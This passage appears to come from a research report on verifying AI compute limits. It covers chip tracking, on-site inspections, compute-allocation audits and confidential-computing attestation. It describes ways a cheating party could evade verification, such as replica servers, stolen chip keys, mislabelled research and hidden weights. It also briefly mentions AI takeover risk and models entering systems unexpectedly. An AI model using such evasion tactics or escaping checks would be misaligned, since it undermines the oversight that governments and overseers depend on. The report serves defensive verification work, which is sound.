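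This method works best on the largest sites. The 404 Media article quotes Epoch AI's warning that it misses obscure data centers, many of them below 100 megawatts. A prover could put 30,000 H100s, which need about 42 megawatts, in a steelworks that already uses more power than that, and the grid connection would look normal.

Public sources are even weaker outside the United States. In early 2025, a separate Epoch AI database of GPU clusters covered only 10–20% of the world's total by computing power, and about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Intelligence agencies would do better than a small nonprofit because they have better satellites and can intercept communications, but nobody has published how much better. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that unilateral methods can show another state's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in computing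 and power, but do not reliably show what its computers do.

### Inspectors on site

Inspectors who can enter a data center can count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. MIRI compares this to inspections under the START nuclear treaties and judges that it could begin almost immediately with current technology. AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors also work alongside the staff and question them, as inspectors do at nuclear power plants and banks.

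BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that companies can pass audits by showing non-functional replica servers while the real chips are somewhere else, so counting servers is not enough. Modern GPUs hold a secret cryptographic key, and an inspector can detect replicas by sending each chip a random number to sign and checking the signature against the registry. A replica has no key and cannot produce a valid signature.

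Inspectors can test a random sample of servers. If 5% of a large site's servers are replicas, testing 90 of them gives a 99% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^90). If only 0.5% are replicas, the chance falls to about 36%, and inspectors need roughly 900 tests to reach 99%. A prover who wants to hide a few chips is therefore better off taking a few from each of many sites, so inspectors have to spread their samples across sites.

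An inspection covers only the places inspectors enter. The agreement could let the verifier demand entry to any building it suspects, but the verifier would still need a reason to suspect a particular building.

### Chips that show where they are

A location check measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. A *landmark server* at a known address sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sent the message, the signal traveled at most 1,500 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 750 kilometers of the server.

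Suppose the registry lists a chip in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore sends it a message. If smugglers have moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from the server, the reply takes at least 17 milliseconds, because no signal travels faster than light. The reply time therefore gives a maximum distance between the server and the chip. Real networks are slower, so this maximum is always larger than the true distance, but measurements from several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

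A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that added delay only widens the area where the chip might be, which itself looks suspicious. Theft of the chip's key is a more serious problem. MIRI warns that current chips were not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it. A thief who extracted the key could load it into an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer every message while the chip trained models in Shenzhen.

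The smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. The verifier then has to list it as missing until an inspector finds it, and ordinary breakdowns will cause false alarms. Daily checks at least let the verifier date the disappearance to within a day, while an annual inspection leaves a year to investigate.

The US Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to establish where exported chips are, through site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, found that signals were the cheapest of these options, according to Infobae. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association had called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives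 told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

On November 30, Nvidia said it would require some AI data centers outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a tiny part of the world's stock. Location signals would also help less between rival states. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could give the United States a backdoor, which Nvidia denies.

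The Chip Security Act would let the government find out that a chip had gone missing, but not switch it off, so the chip would keep working even if the location check were perfect. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year under which advanced processors would need a license to operate.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues organize verification into six layers, three that use hardware and three that use people. They intend each layer to be largely independent of the others and, if fully built, to provide meaningful evidence by itself. The scheme is meant only for projects that use thousands of AI chips over several months.

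| Layer | What it can catch that others miss | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The exact software and data in a job | A chip from an untrusted supplier, or one the prover has altered |
| Network taps between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work, even if the chip's own reports are false | Connections without a tap |
| Power meters and other analog sensors | Physical activity that the logs omit | Work disguised to use the expected amount of power |
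| Whistleblower programs | A secret site, or the true purpose of a declared job | A small and loyal team |
| Interviews of staff | Contradictions between people who would never come forward | Good liars, and people the verifier never meets |
| National intelligence | Activity where the prover admits nobody | Findings that are hard to prove to third parties |

The three hardware layers provide the most detail, but they all depend on a good count of the chips. Someone has to install a tap or a sensor before it can record anything, and a chip's security features help only if the verifier can communicate with the chip. A hidden data center needs electricians, engineers and suppliers, and any of them might reveal chips that nobody has counted.

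Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If 500 people know about a secret site and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. With 50 people, it is about 22%. Assuming independence overstates the chance of a report, because a government can choose its most loyal staff, watch them and threaten their families. It can also divide the work so that, for example, the electricians think they are wiring a weather center.

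Inspectors can use interviews to question staff who would not come forward on their own. An inspector can ask ten engineers separately what they did last March and compare the answers, or ask the transport manager about deliveries that do not match the registry. A prover can prepare its staff for such questions. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues caution that they would be open to abuse. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the prover's consent, but a government that has learned of a secret site from an agent may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the agent.

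Baker and colleagues expect the personnel layers to give some assurance with little preparation, so these layers can start early. They think a determined prover will probably be able to circumvent the hardware layers until research advances substantially. They treat satellite images and other open sources as less robust supplements.

### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace about 98.5% of existing chips. As Astral Codex Ten explains, most of the chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

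The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects gives a more detailed estimate for a cheating Chinese government. A commenter quotes it on the group's *Plan A*, a list of topics for further research. If China starts diverting chips one year before the agreement and both countries act competently, the supplement estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is less than 1.4% of the total only if the world has more than 107 million, so the estimate describes a later and larger stock than today's. The 1.5% that Astral Codex Ten leaves untraced is just above this range.

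The group accepts a hidden stock of this size because it expects a secret project to be slow. Its best guess is that cutting research computing to a tenth makes an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, six times slower. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with 1.5% of the computing would go about 26 times slower, and progress that would otherwise take six months would take 13 years. This fits the group's conclusion that the danger is more than a decade away. But its 80% interval for the slowdown per tenfold cut runs from 3.5 to 8 times, and at 3.5 the same project would take about five years.

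The AI Futures Project says that it remains substantially uncertain about the estimate and that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects. In the comments, one reader asks what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use. The group answers that algorithms spread to secret projects but chips do not, so Plan A deliberately lets legal projects add computing power while it restrains new algorithms. In the discussion of the original scenario, another reader considers a regime in which both governments would know about any extremely efficient algorithm and either could run it secretly on hidden chips.

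Smuggling is another reason for caution. Epoch AI thinks 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is about 1.1% of today's estimated stock, not counting any smuggled since. Smuggled chips also have the least reliable sales records. The Chinese government could find many of them by inspecting its own companies, but it could also leave them off the registry if it wanted a secret project. The 98.5% estimate is therefore a plausible target for a well-run agreement, but current export enforcement falls well short of it.

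### A tenth of one percent

Hiding even a small share of the world's chips leaves enough for a lot of training. Suppose the world has 10 million chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the prover hides 0.1% of them. At full use, those 10,000 chips would do 10^19 FLOP per second and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

The current estimate is 60 million H100-equivalents, so 0.1% is 60,000 chips. They would take about 19 days to complete the run at full use, or about 48 days at 40% of peak, the rate used in the earlier calculation of unaccounted chip-hours.

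| Hidden chips | Days to 10^26 FLOP at full use | Days at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (0.1% of 10 million) | 116 | 289 |
| 60,000 (0.1% of 60 million) | 19 | 48 |
| 840,000 (1.4% of 60 million) | 1.4 | 3.4 |

A secret project would probably do worse than this, because it has to test ideas and repeat failed runs, and it may lack the fast cables that large clusters use. If only a quarter of its chip time goes into the final run, the 60,000 chips need a little over six months. But an H100 does about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as the 10^15 assumed here, so training in that format could halve the time. Either way, the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would give little protection, because 60,000 chips at 40% of peak would reach it in about 12 hours.

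These chips would need about 84 megawatts if they were H100s, and less if they were newer models. Epoch AI's satellite search misses many sites in this power range.

Even a good audit of a declared site does not cover undeclared sites. To find the 60,000 hidden chips, the verifier needs to find a gap in the registry, spot a suspicious power line or hear from a whistleblower.

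## Audit one company on behalf of others

Once a verifier has found a company's chips, it needs to know what the company ran on them. This is easiest when the company is subject to the same courts as the parties that want assurance, as when Anthropic and Google want assurance about OpenAI.

The companies have a motive to ask for audits of one another, because each fears losing ground if it slows down alone. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, as Rodriguez notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026).

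### A log of every job

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a way for companies to show one another how they use their chips. Each company would log everything its chips do, sort the work into categories, publish a summary about every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check it. Dean and Larsen call the result a *verified compute allocation disclosure*.

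Every entry in the log gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. The other details depend on the kind of work:

| Work | Who ran it | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and data, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started in turn |
| Customers' use of models | The customer's key or login | Model, amount of text, transcript, and whether the text later feeds into training |
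| The company's own use of models | An internal key | The same, plus any AI research jobs the model launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | The job's owner | Model, amount of text, transcript, and the work it monitors |

The company leaves out transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid it to keep them.

The links between entries make the log harder to fake. In Dean and Larsen's sample database, one customer's traffic totals 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and a misuse classifier has processed the same number. A company that invented customer traffic to cover a training run would also have to invent matching login and monitoring records. The links also let an auditor follow an AI agent that starts a hundred experiments by itself.

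The company then adds up the chip-hours in a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose it uses 10,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips for research and 40,000 H100s to serve customers. Research takes 37% of the computing if the company counts a TPUv7 as 2.3 H100s, but 27% if it counts one as 1.5. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

Next, AI systems and people classify each job as capability research or other work. Capability research covers training stronger models, experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and any internal use of models that helps with these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capability research. The 20 small training runs in the earlier example, which could teach a team about both biological weapons and reasoning, would therefore fall under a cap. Dean and Larsen admit they have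 no crisp definition of capability research, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with computing classified as other work.

In August, the AI Futures Project, where both of them work, had suggested a way around this problem in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this share for capability research would be paying for work its competitors could use, so an auditor would only need to check that the company had published the work. But a company would avoid using its best production code in research it had to publish, which could make the safety work less relevant to its real models.

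### From 66% to 20%

Larsen and Dean (2026) also posted the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, with two example disclosures. The first shows a company racing at full speed, and the second shows the same company after it has moved computing away from capability research.

| Use of computing | Racing | Slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
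| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capability share, which falls from 66% to 20%. (The 1% is calculated by subtraction.) A company with 100,000 identical chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks, so its capability research would drop from about 22.2 million chip-hours to 6.7 million. Most of the difference goes to customers, so the company would have to sell about two and a half times as much computing as before or leave chips idle.

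Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are "not very confident in any given detail".

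Auditors have another reason to count all research, not only large training runs. If they merely delayed the large runs, researchers would keep finding better algorithms and could use them all at once when the runs resumed. Lifland (2026), also of the AI Futures Project, calls this a "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* and adds that China could steal the unused algorithms in the meantime. Lifland also argues that a waiting period between models needs the same log, because an auditor has to know that no internal job is running the restricted model.

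### Loopholes and the 6% error

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that publishes its figures voluntarily gains little by falsifying them. Under a cap, every chip-hour of research that it hides or relabels is an extra chip-hour of progress, so the cap creates the pressure that the log then has to withstand. The loopholes are of four main types:

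- *Missing work*: the company runs jobs on chips that its logging software does not cover.
- *False entries*: the log includes a job but gives the wrong owner, purpose or number of hours.
- *Outside computing*: another firm does part of the work, for example by generating training data, and sends back the results.
- *Generous classification*: the entry is accurate, but the company labels capability research as something else.

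Dean and Larsen worry most about the last two, because they can happen without anyone explicitly lying. If a company's bonuses depend on staying under the cap, managers will tend to describe borderline projects as safety work, and many will believe it.

To address outside computing, the AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company does no such work, so that an executive who signs it cannot later claim to have misunderstood. To find false entries in the log or work missing from it, auditors need to see more than the log itself. They might have an employee's access to the company's systems, work inside the company, or read the traffic on its network cables, although reading the traffic could expose customers' conversations. The company could also keep the logs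 in enclaves, which would make them harder to alter.

To catch capability research classified as something else, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to their computing. If 5% of the computing classified as non-capability is really capability research, a sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one such project (1 − 0.95^30). After four reports, or eight weeks, the chance is 99.8%. Someone still has to recognize the project from its description, which clever wording could make difficult. Random sampling therefore works better against a large fraud than against many small exaggerations.

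With additional measures, Dean and Larsen argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat. This figure comes from argument and not from a trial. It is safest to read it as a share of all the company's computing. A company that reported 20% for capability research might then really be using 26%, and its research computing would have fallen by 61% instead of 70%. That is still a large slowdown. Under a 15% cap, the same error would let a company do 1.4 times as much research as the rule allowed. (If the 6% applied only to the reported figure, 20% would mean at most 21.2%.)

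The same error would be too large for verifying a ban on large training runs. Six percent of 100,000 chips is 6,000 chips, which could do 10^24 FLOP in under five days if each ran at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second. Dean and Larsen's audit therefore suits a rule about the pace of research much better than it suits the limits in MIRI's draft treaty.

### What a legal system adds

An auditor working in the company's own country can rely on whistleblowers and courts as well as software. The AI Futures Project thinks that if a government imposes harsh penalties, interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them by law might be enough to verify how a company divides its computing power, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access. A court can order a company to hand over its messages and make its engineers testify under oath, so an executive who orders a false log risks being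 exposed by anyone who helped write it.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their disclosures in documents where a false statement has consequences. They would begin with the safety frameworks that California's law SB 53 requires of frontier developers, then move to financial reports or a regulation with stronger penalties. Chief executives of listed American companies personally certify their financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Dean and Larsen expect such a rule to make chief executives and boards check their own companies much more carefully. Executives could still lie, and employees could conspire without their knowledge.

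Financial auditors can check the log against customer payments. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips wants to pass off 10% of its computing as customer traffic. It would have to invent 3.4 million chip-hours of customer use every two weeks. If customers normally pay $5 per chip-hour, that means about $17 million in false sales, and auditors can write to the customers and ask whether they paid. This check doesn't work for free chatbots, whose users pay nothing, so auditors would have to verify that traffic another way.

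A foreign state has almost none of this help. It cannot subpoena an American company, and an engineer who described the company's training runs to Chinese inspectors might be prosecuted at home. The AI Futures Project notes that it would be harder for the United States and China to agree on auditors than for Washington to appoint them. A government can also alter machines in a data center or tamper with their parts before delivery. For these reasons the group considers embedded auditors sufficient for domestic rules but wants stronger, hardware-based checks between states.

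### The White House accord

No American company has to undergo this kind of audit yet. The closest thing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The accord describes four steps for each company: internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

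The accord has no legal force. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signers mostly "believe" each company "should" take these steps, and argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words because they make a breach impossible to prove. Its author negotiated security agreements for the federal committee that reviews foreign investments, where the law requires every agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord ends more firmly, stating that the companies "are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but it sets no penalty for a company that changes its mind.

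On December 3, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team by the end of December, when the external auditors are also due, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement that CNA quotes. The external auditors will monitor model safety, including whether models get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The statement does not require them to count chip-hours or find out how much computing goes to capability research.

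In 2026, Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review internal data and interview staff. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others develop AI faster. Readers have to trust METR on the redacted details, and would have to trust a compute auditor in the same way.

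A law could make audits compulsory. In June 2026, members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have the federal government license independent auditors and require frontier developers to hire one. The auditor would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, whereas auditors under Illinois's SB 315 check only whether the company follows its own safety plan. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised the draft but expected opposition from House Democrats and doubts among Republican leaders.

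### Antitrust

Without a law, the companies could agree on a cap themselves, but US antitrust law makes that risky. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint cap on research could look like one. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. An antitrust suit filed in September 2026 challenges coordinated slowing by AI companies.

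Separate disclosures carry less risk because each company publishes its own figures and decides independently how to respond to the others. Larsen and Dean hope this would start a "race to the top" as evidence of danger grows. The companies would still need careful lawyers, since a plaintiff could argue that a public offer to slow down if others do is an invitation to collude. If Congress imposed the same cap on every company, they would not need to make agreements with each other.

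### What a rival would still doubt

A rival American company would probably believe a well-audited figure to within several percentage points. It would have more reason to doubt the auditor, because the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, who might hesitate to classify a profitable client's safety project as capability research. A regulator could assign and rotate auditors, but the rival would still rely on judgments it could not review without seeing the projects.

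A Chinese official reading the same disclosure would doubt the log itself, because the company's own software writes it. Washington could order the company to keep a second log, tell the auditor to sign the first and forbid the staff to talk. American officials would have the same reason to doubt a Chinese company's log.

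## Run an audit inside a secure enclave

An enclave could remove much of a foreign official's doubt about a company's log. It protects a program from the machine's owner, and the processor signs a statement identifying that program. An auditor in Beijing could then check what a server in Virginia is running without trusting its operators, though the auditor would have to trust the company that made the chip.

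### How an enclave works

The administrator of an ordinary computer can read everything on it. In a cloud data center, a program called a *hypervisor* divides each server into *virtual machines*, which behave like separate computers and may belong to different customers. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can copy a customer's data out of memory or change a customer's program while it runs.

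An enclave prevents this through isolation and encryption. The processor's circuits stop all other software, including the hypervisor, from reading the enclave's data. The processor also encrypts that data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that it generates at startup and keeps where no software can read it. Someone who copies the contents of the memory chips gets only scrambled data. The owner can still switch the enclave off, and Gloria Z notes that an observer can see the pattern of its memory use.

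Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single, specially written program and gave it little memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so companies can move existing software into one without rewriting it. Cloud providers sell this service as *confidential computing*.

Secrecy alone would help a cheat, who could train a forbidden model in an enclave where no inspector could look. The verifier therefore also needs proof of which program is inside. The machine creates this proof as it starts, by hashing each piece of software before running it and adding the hash to a protected register. If H is the hash function and the register starts at 0, the steps are:

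- R1 = H(0, H(firmware))
- R2 = H(R1, H(kernel)), where the kernel is the core of the operating system
- R3 = H(R2, H(inference program))

The final value, R3, is the *measurement*. If the owner loads an altered kernel, R2 changes, and so does R3. Loading something else afterward cannot restore the expected value, because nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash.

The processor then signs the measurement. The manufacturer has fused a secret key into each chip. That key certifies a second key, the *attestation key*, which signs reports. Anyone can check a signature against certificates that the manufacturer publishes. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intel's TDX does this in two steps. The processor first produces an internal report that only the same machine can check. A small, separate Intel enclave on that machine then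 checks the report and turns it into a signed *quote* that outsiders can verify.

The prover could save a good report from March and send it again in May, after loading a different program. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a fresh random number, called a *nonce*, and the processor includes it in the signed report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses a nonce this way to let outsiders check an AI system that scores grant applications.

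The enclave also generates a pair of encryption keys and puts the public one in its report. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the enclave can decrypt it. A developer who wants to send secret weights to the enclave checks the report before sending the key that decrypts them. If the machine's owner has changed the program, the measurement does not match and the developer does not send the key.

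A matching measurement identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless. Somebody has to read its source code and confirm that this code produces the measured program. The surest way to confirm this is a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file and therefore an identical hash.

### Extend the enclave to GPUs

An ordinary processor is far too slow to run a large AI model, so the protected area has to include the GPUs. These are separate devices with their own memory, and the owner of the server could tap the connection between them and the processor.

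In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out how Nvidia's version works on the H100. Much of the system is closed-source, so they intercepted messages between Nvidia's software and the chip and compared them with the company's patents. Nvidia burns a secret identity key into each GPU at the factory, and only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. At startup, the GPU checks Nvidia's signatures on its firmware and sets up a firewall against the rest of the server. The Nvidia driver, which runs in the enclave on the ordinary processor, then agrees on a shared secret with the GPU, and both use it to derive the keys that encrypt the traffic between them.

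Data is unencrypted inside the GPU because the GPU has to compute with it. Nvidia's security claims do not cover attacks that involve opening the chip package and probing the circuits.

Until recently this worked for only one GPU at a time. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* called this the central limitation of enclaves for AI governance, since frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips. Two months later, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared performance on the same work with the protection on and off, using a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, which also encrypt the traffic between them.

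Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its speed, and training on all eight GPUs lost 10–13%. The arithmetic ran as fast as before, so almost all the slowdown came from encrypting communication, which training requires more of. Configuration also mattered. In a synthetic test of inference, a program that sent the GPU about 181 commands per step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When the program combined the commands in advance, the slowdown fell to 4%. Popular inference software in its standard form lost 30–40% of its speed.

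Older hardware slows down more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that throughput fell by 17.7% and 21.1% in tests on one H100. On new chips, though, the slowdown is no longer a good reason to reject enclaves for a rule that permits only inference. It matters more for permitted training, where a 10–13% slowdown on 100,000 chips is equivalent to losing 10,000 to 13,000 of them. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the links between servers, which carry much of the traffic in a run of that size.

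### Read one attestation report

Suppose an inspector wants to check a server with eight GPUs that should be running an approved inference program. The inspector sends a nonce and receives a bundle of evidence. Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification*, a guide for customers of the startup's monitoring service, lists the main contents and explains how to check them directly with the chipmakers. Together with the enclave's public key, there are seven items to check:

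- *Signature and certificates.* A chain of certificates links the key that signed the report to a root certificate published by Intel. If every link is valid, the inspector may conclude that a genuine Intel processor signed the report, unless someone has stolen a key.
- *Nonce.* If the report contains the number that the inspector just sent, the processor signed it after the request, so the prover is not reusing an old report.
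- *Launch measurement.* This is the hash of the virtual machine's initial contents. If it equals the hash that the inspector gets by building the approved source code, the server started with the approved software.
- *Runtime measurements.* These hashes cover what the machine loaded later, such as settings and, if the program records them, the model's weights. A match with an approved model's hash means that the program loaded that model. The inspector can conclude nothing about a setting that the measurements omit.
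- *Firmware version.* The inspector compares it with the chipmaker's security warnings. If it is out of date, an attacker may have been able to break into the enclave, and the valid signature is worth much less.
- *GPU reports.* Each GPU signs its own report, which leads back to a root certificate from Nvidia. As *EnclaveX* (2026) explains, the verifier can confirm that a GPU is genuine and in its protected mode, and compare its measurements with reference values. The approved startup program should collect these reports itself and add the results to the processor's signed report. Otherwise the prover could attach reports from eight other GPUs.
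- *Public key.* If the other items are valid, the inspector may encrypt secret data with this key and expect that only this enclave can read it.

The firmware version matters because firmware is part of the *trusted computing base*, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the enclave to be secure. Here that includes the processor, the kernel, the Nvidia driver and the GPUs' closed firmware.

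If everything matches, the inspector may conclude that this server had the approved program and model loaded when it answered. Lucid Computing warns that an attestation describes only the moment it was made, so the inspector has to repeat the request. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests signed responses every few seconds, which would leave the prover little time to tamper with the hardware. One server's report is not evidence about any other server, or about other virtual machines on the same server.

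### Have every chip attest to an inference program

To verify a ban on all training, the two sides could agree on one inference program and require every server to attest that it is running it. The program would contain no code for changing weights and would load only models whose hashes were on an approved list. Gloria Z suggests that the program could also record how much computing each request uses and regularly add a summary to a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The inspector would not need to read any customer's conversations.

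A data center with 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 eight-GPU servers. If 1,238 attest correctly on a given day, the other 12 servers, with 96 GPUs, might be training. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as assumed earlier, 96 GPUs would need about 300 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would have time to visit. They would have only about three days to stop a run of 10^22 FLOP.

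The approved program must also restrict what the GPUs can run, because a customer who could submit arbitrary code could use it for training. Developers update their inference software often, and every update would change the measurement and need another review. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies the same idea on a smaller scale. It gives a user signed evidence that an approved open-source program handled an AI agent's response.

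This method does not cover what happens to the output, which a laboratory could still copy to a hidden site and use for training.

### Have chips certify each job

If an agreement allows some training, a list of approved inference programs is not enough. Baker and colleagues propose *workload certificates*, which are signed records of each job produced by the chips that run it. The proposal depends on *secure boot*, which prevents a chip from running system software that lacks an approved signature. The chipmaker normally approves the software, but the parties might be able to transfer that authority to the verifier.

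Each job would go through these steps:

1. The prover declares whether the job is training or inference, and which parts of memory will hold the weights, the training data and users' data.
2. The system software compares the declaration with the code and the data moving through the chips. In training, for example, it would expect the chips to exchange gradients at every step.
3. The system software checks the job against the agreement, for example by testing whether the model passed a required safety evaluation.
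4. The chips sign a certificate with the results.

The system software can run the checks itself, run the verifier's secret tests in an enclave, or sign a record of the data for the verifier to test later. A cheating prover could hide the weights in output that looks like ordinary text, so the software has to follow the data inside the cluster rather than assume that whatever leaves at the end is the trained model. Recognizing disguised weights is still an unsolved problem.

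A prover might also withhold the certificate of a forbidden job. Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to detect this:

- Each chip keeps a permanent count of its certificates. If the count is 5,212 and the prover hands over 5,209, three are missing.
- The chips keep the certificates in ordinary memory and stay powered on. A password that the verifier supplied at startup would vanish from memory if anyone had switched them off.
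- Each certificate includes the chip-hours that the job used, so missing certificates leave a gap in the compute accounting.
- The chips slow down unless they regularly send their certificates to the verifier and receive a confirmation.

The permanent count gives the clearest signal, but it reveals a hidden job only if the chip was running the approved system software at the time. Altered chips could also do secret work alongside unaltered ones. To prevent this, every chip in a cluster would check that the others were running the same software before working with them.

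Chantasantitam and colleagues have built part of such a system, using Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100. It produces signed evidence about training, fine-tuning, testing and inference without revealing the model or the data. Training data is often too large for the enclave's memory, so it stays on a disk that the owner controls. Because the program reads it from there in random order, the owner could swap some of it during the run.

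Their program therefore hashes each record as it enters the enclave and combines the hashes in a way that does not depend on their order. In a simplified version that adds them up, hashes of 17, 42 and 8 total 67 in any order, and replacing one of the records would change the total. The verifier compares the result with the prover's commitment to the dataset. These checks slowed common operations in the enclave by less than 11%. The evidence shows which data went into a declared run, but a laboratory could leave another run undeclared, so the verifier would still need a count of certificates or something like it.

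### Run the auditor's code on the prover's logs

An audit can also run inside an enclave. Dean and Larsen's job log contains code, data and customers' conversations that a company would never give to a foreign inspector. Confidential computing would let the inspector's program read the log and show the inspector only the result.

The prover and the verifier first agree on the program, and each reads its code. The prover checks the enclave's attestation and sends its encrypted log. The program hashes the log and compares the result with the commitments that the verifier received when the work was done. It then adds up the chip-hours, looks for jobs that break the rule, and releases an agreed verdict such as "pass" or "fail". The enclave signs the verdict together with the hashes of the program and the log.

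The program could include an AI model that classifies every job, whereas Dean and Larsen would publish about 30 projects in each report. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, so the prover could not prepare for them. Baker and colleagues point out that the prover can limit what a secret test reveals by allowing only a very short answer, or by letting the test run a model without reading its weights.

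A one-bit answer is useless for copying a model's weights, but it can reveal whether the laboratory has tried a particular training method. A verifier that asked 1,000 yes-or-no questions could learn 1,000 such secrets. The two sides therefore have to agree on the subject of each test as well as the length of its answer.

The verdict also depends on the log being accurate. If the company's software recorded a training run as customer traffic, the program in the enclave could run correctly and still miss it. The log therefore needs support from workload certificates or another source that the company does not control.

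### Test a model without seeing it

Some rules depend on a model's abilities. Amodei's proposed wait, for example, requires somebody to determine whether a new model is much more capable than earlier ones. The developer does not want to share the weights, and the auditor does not want to share the test questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. An enclave can keep both secret. The UK AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues.

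Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that also lets the public check the result. Their system uses three enclaves in sequence:

1. An enclave compresses the model, if necessary, and publishes signed hashes of the original and compressed versions.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model to a second enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed record that links the score to the hashes of the model and the tests.
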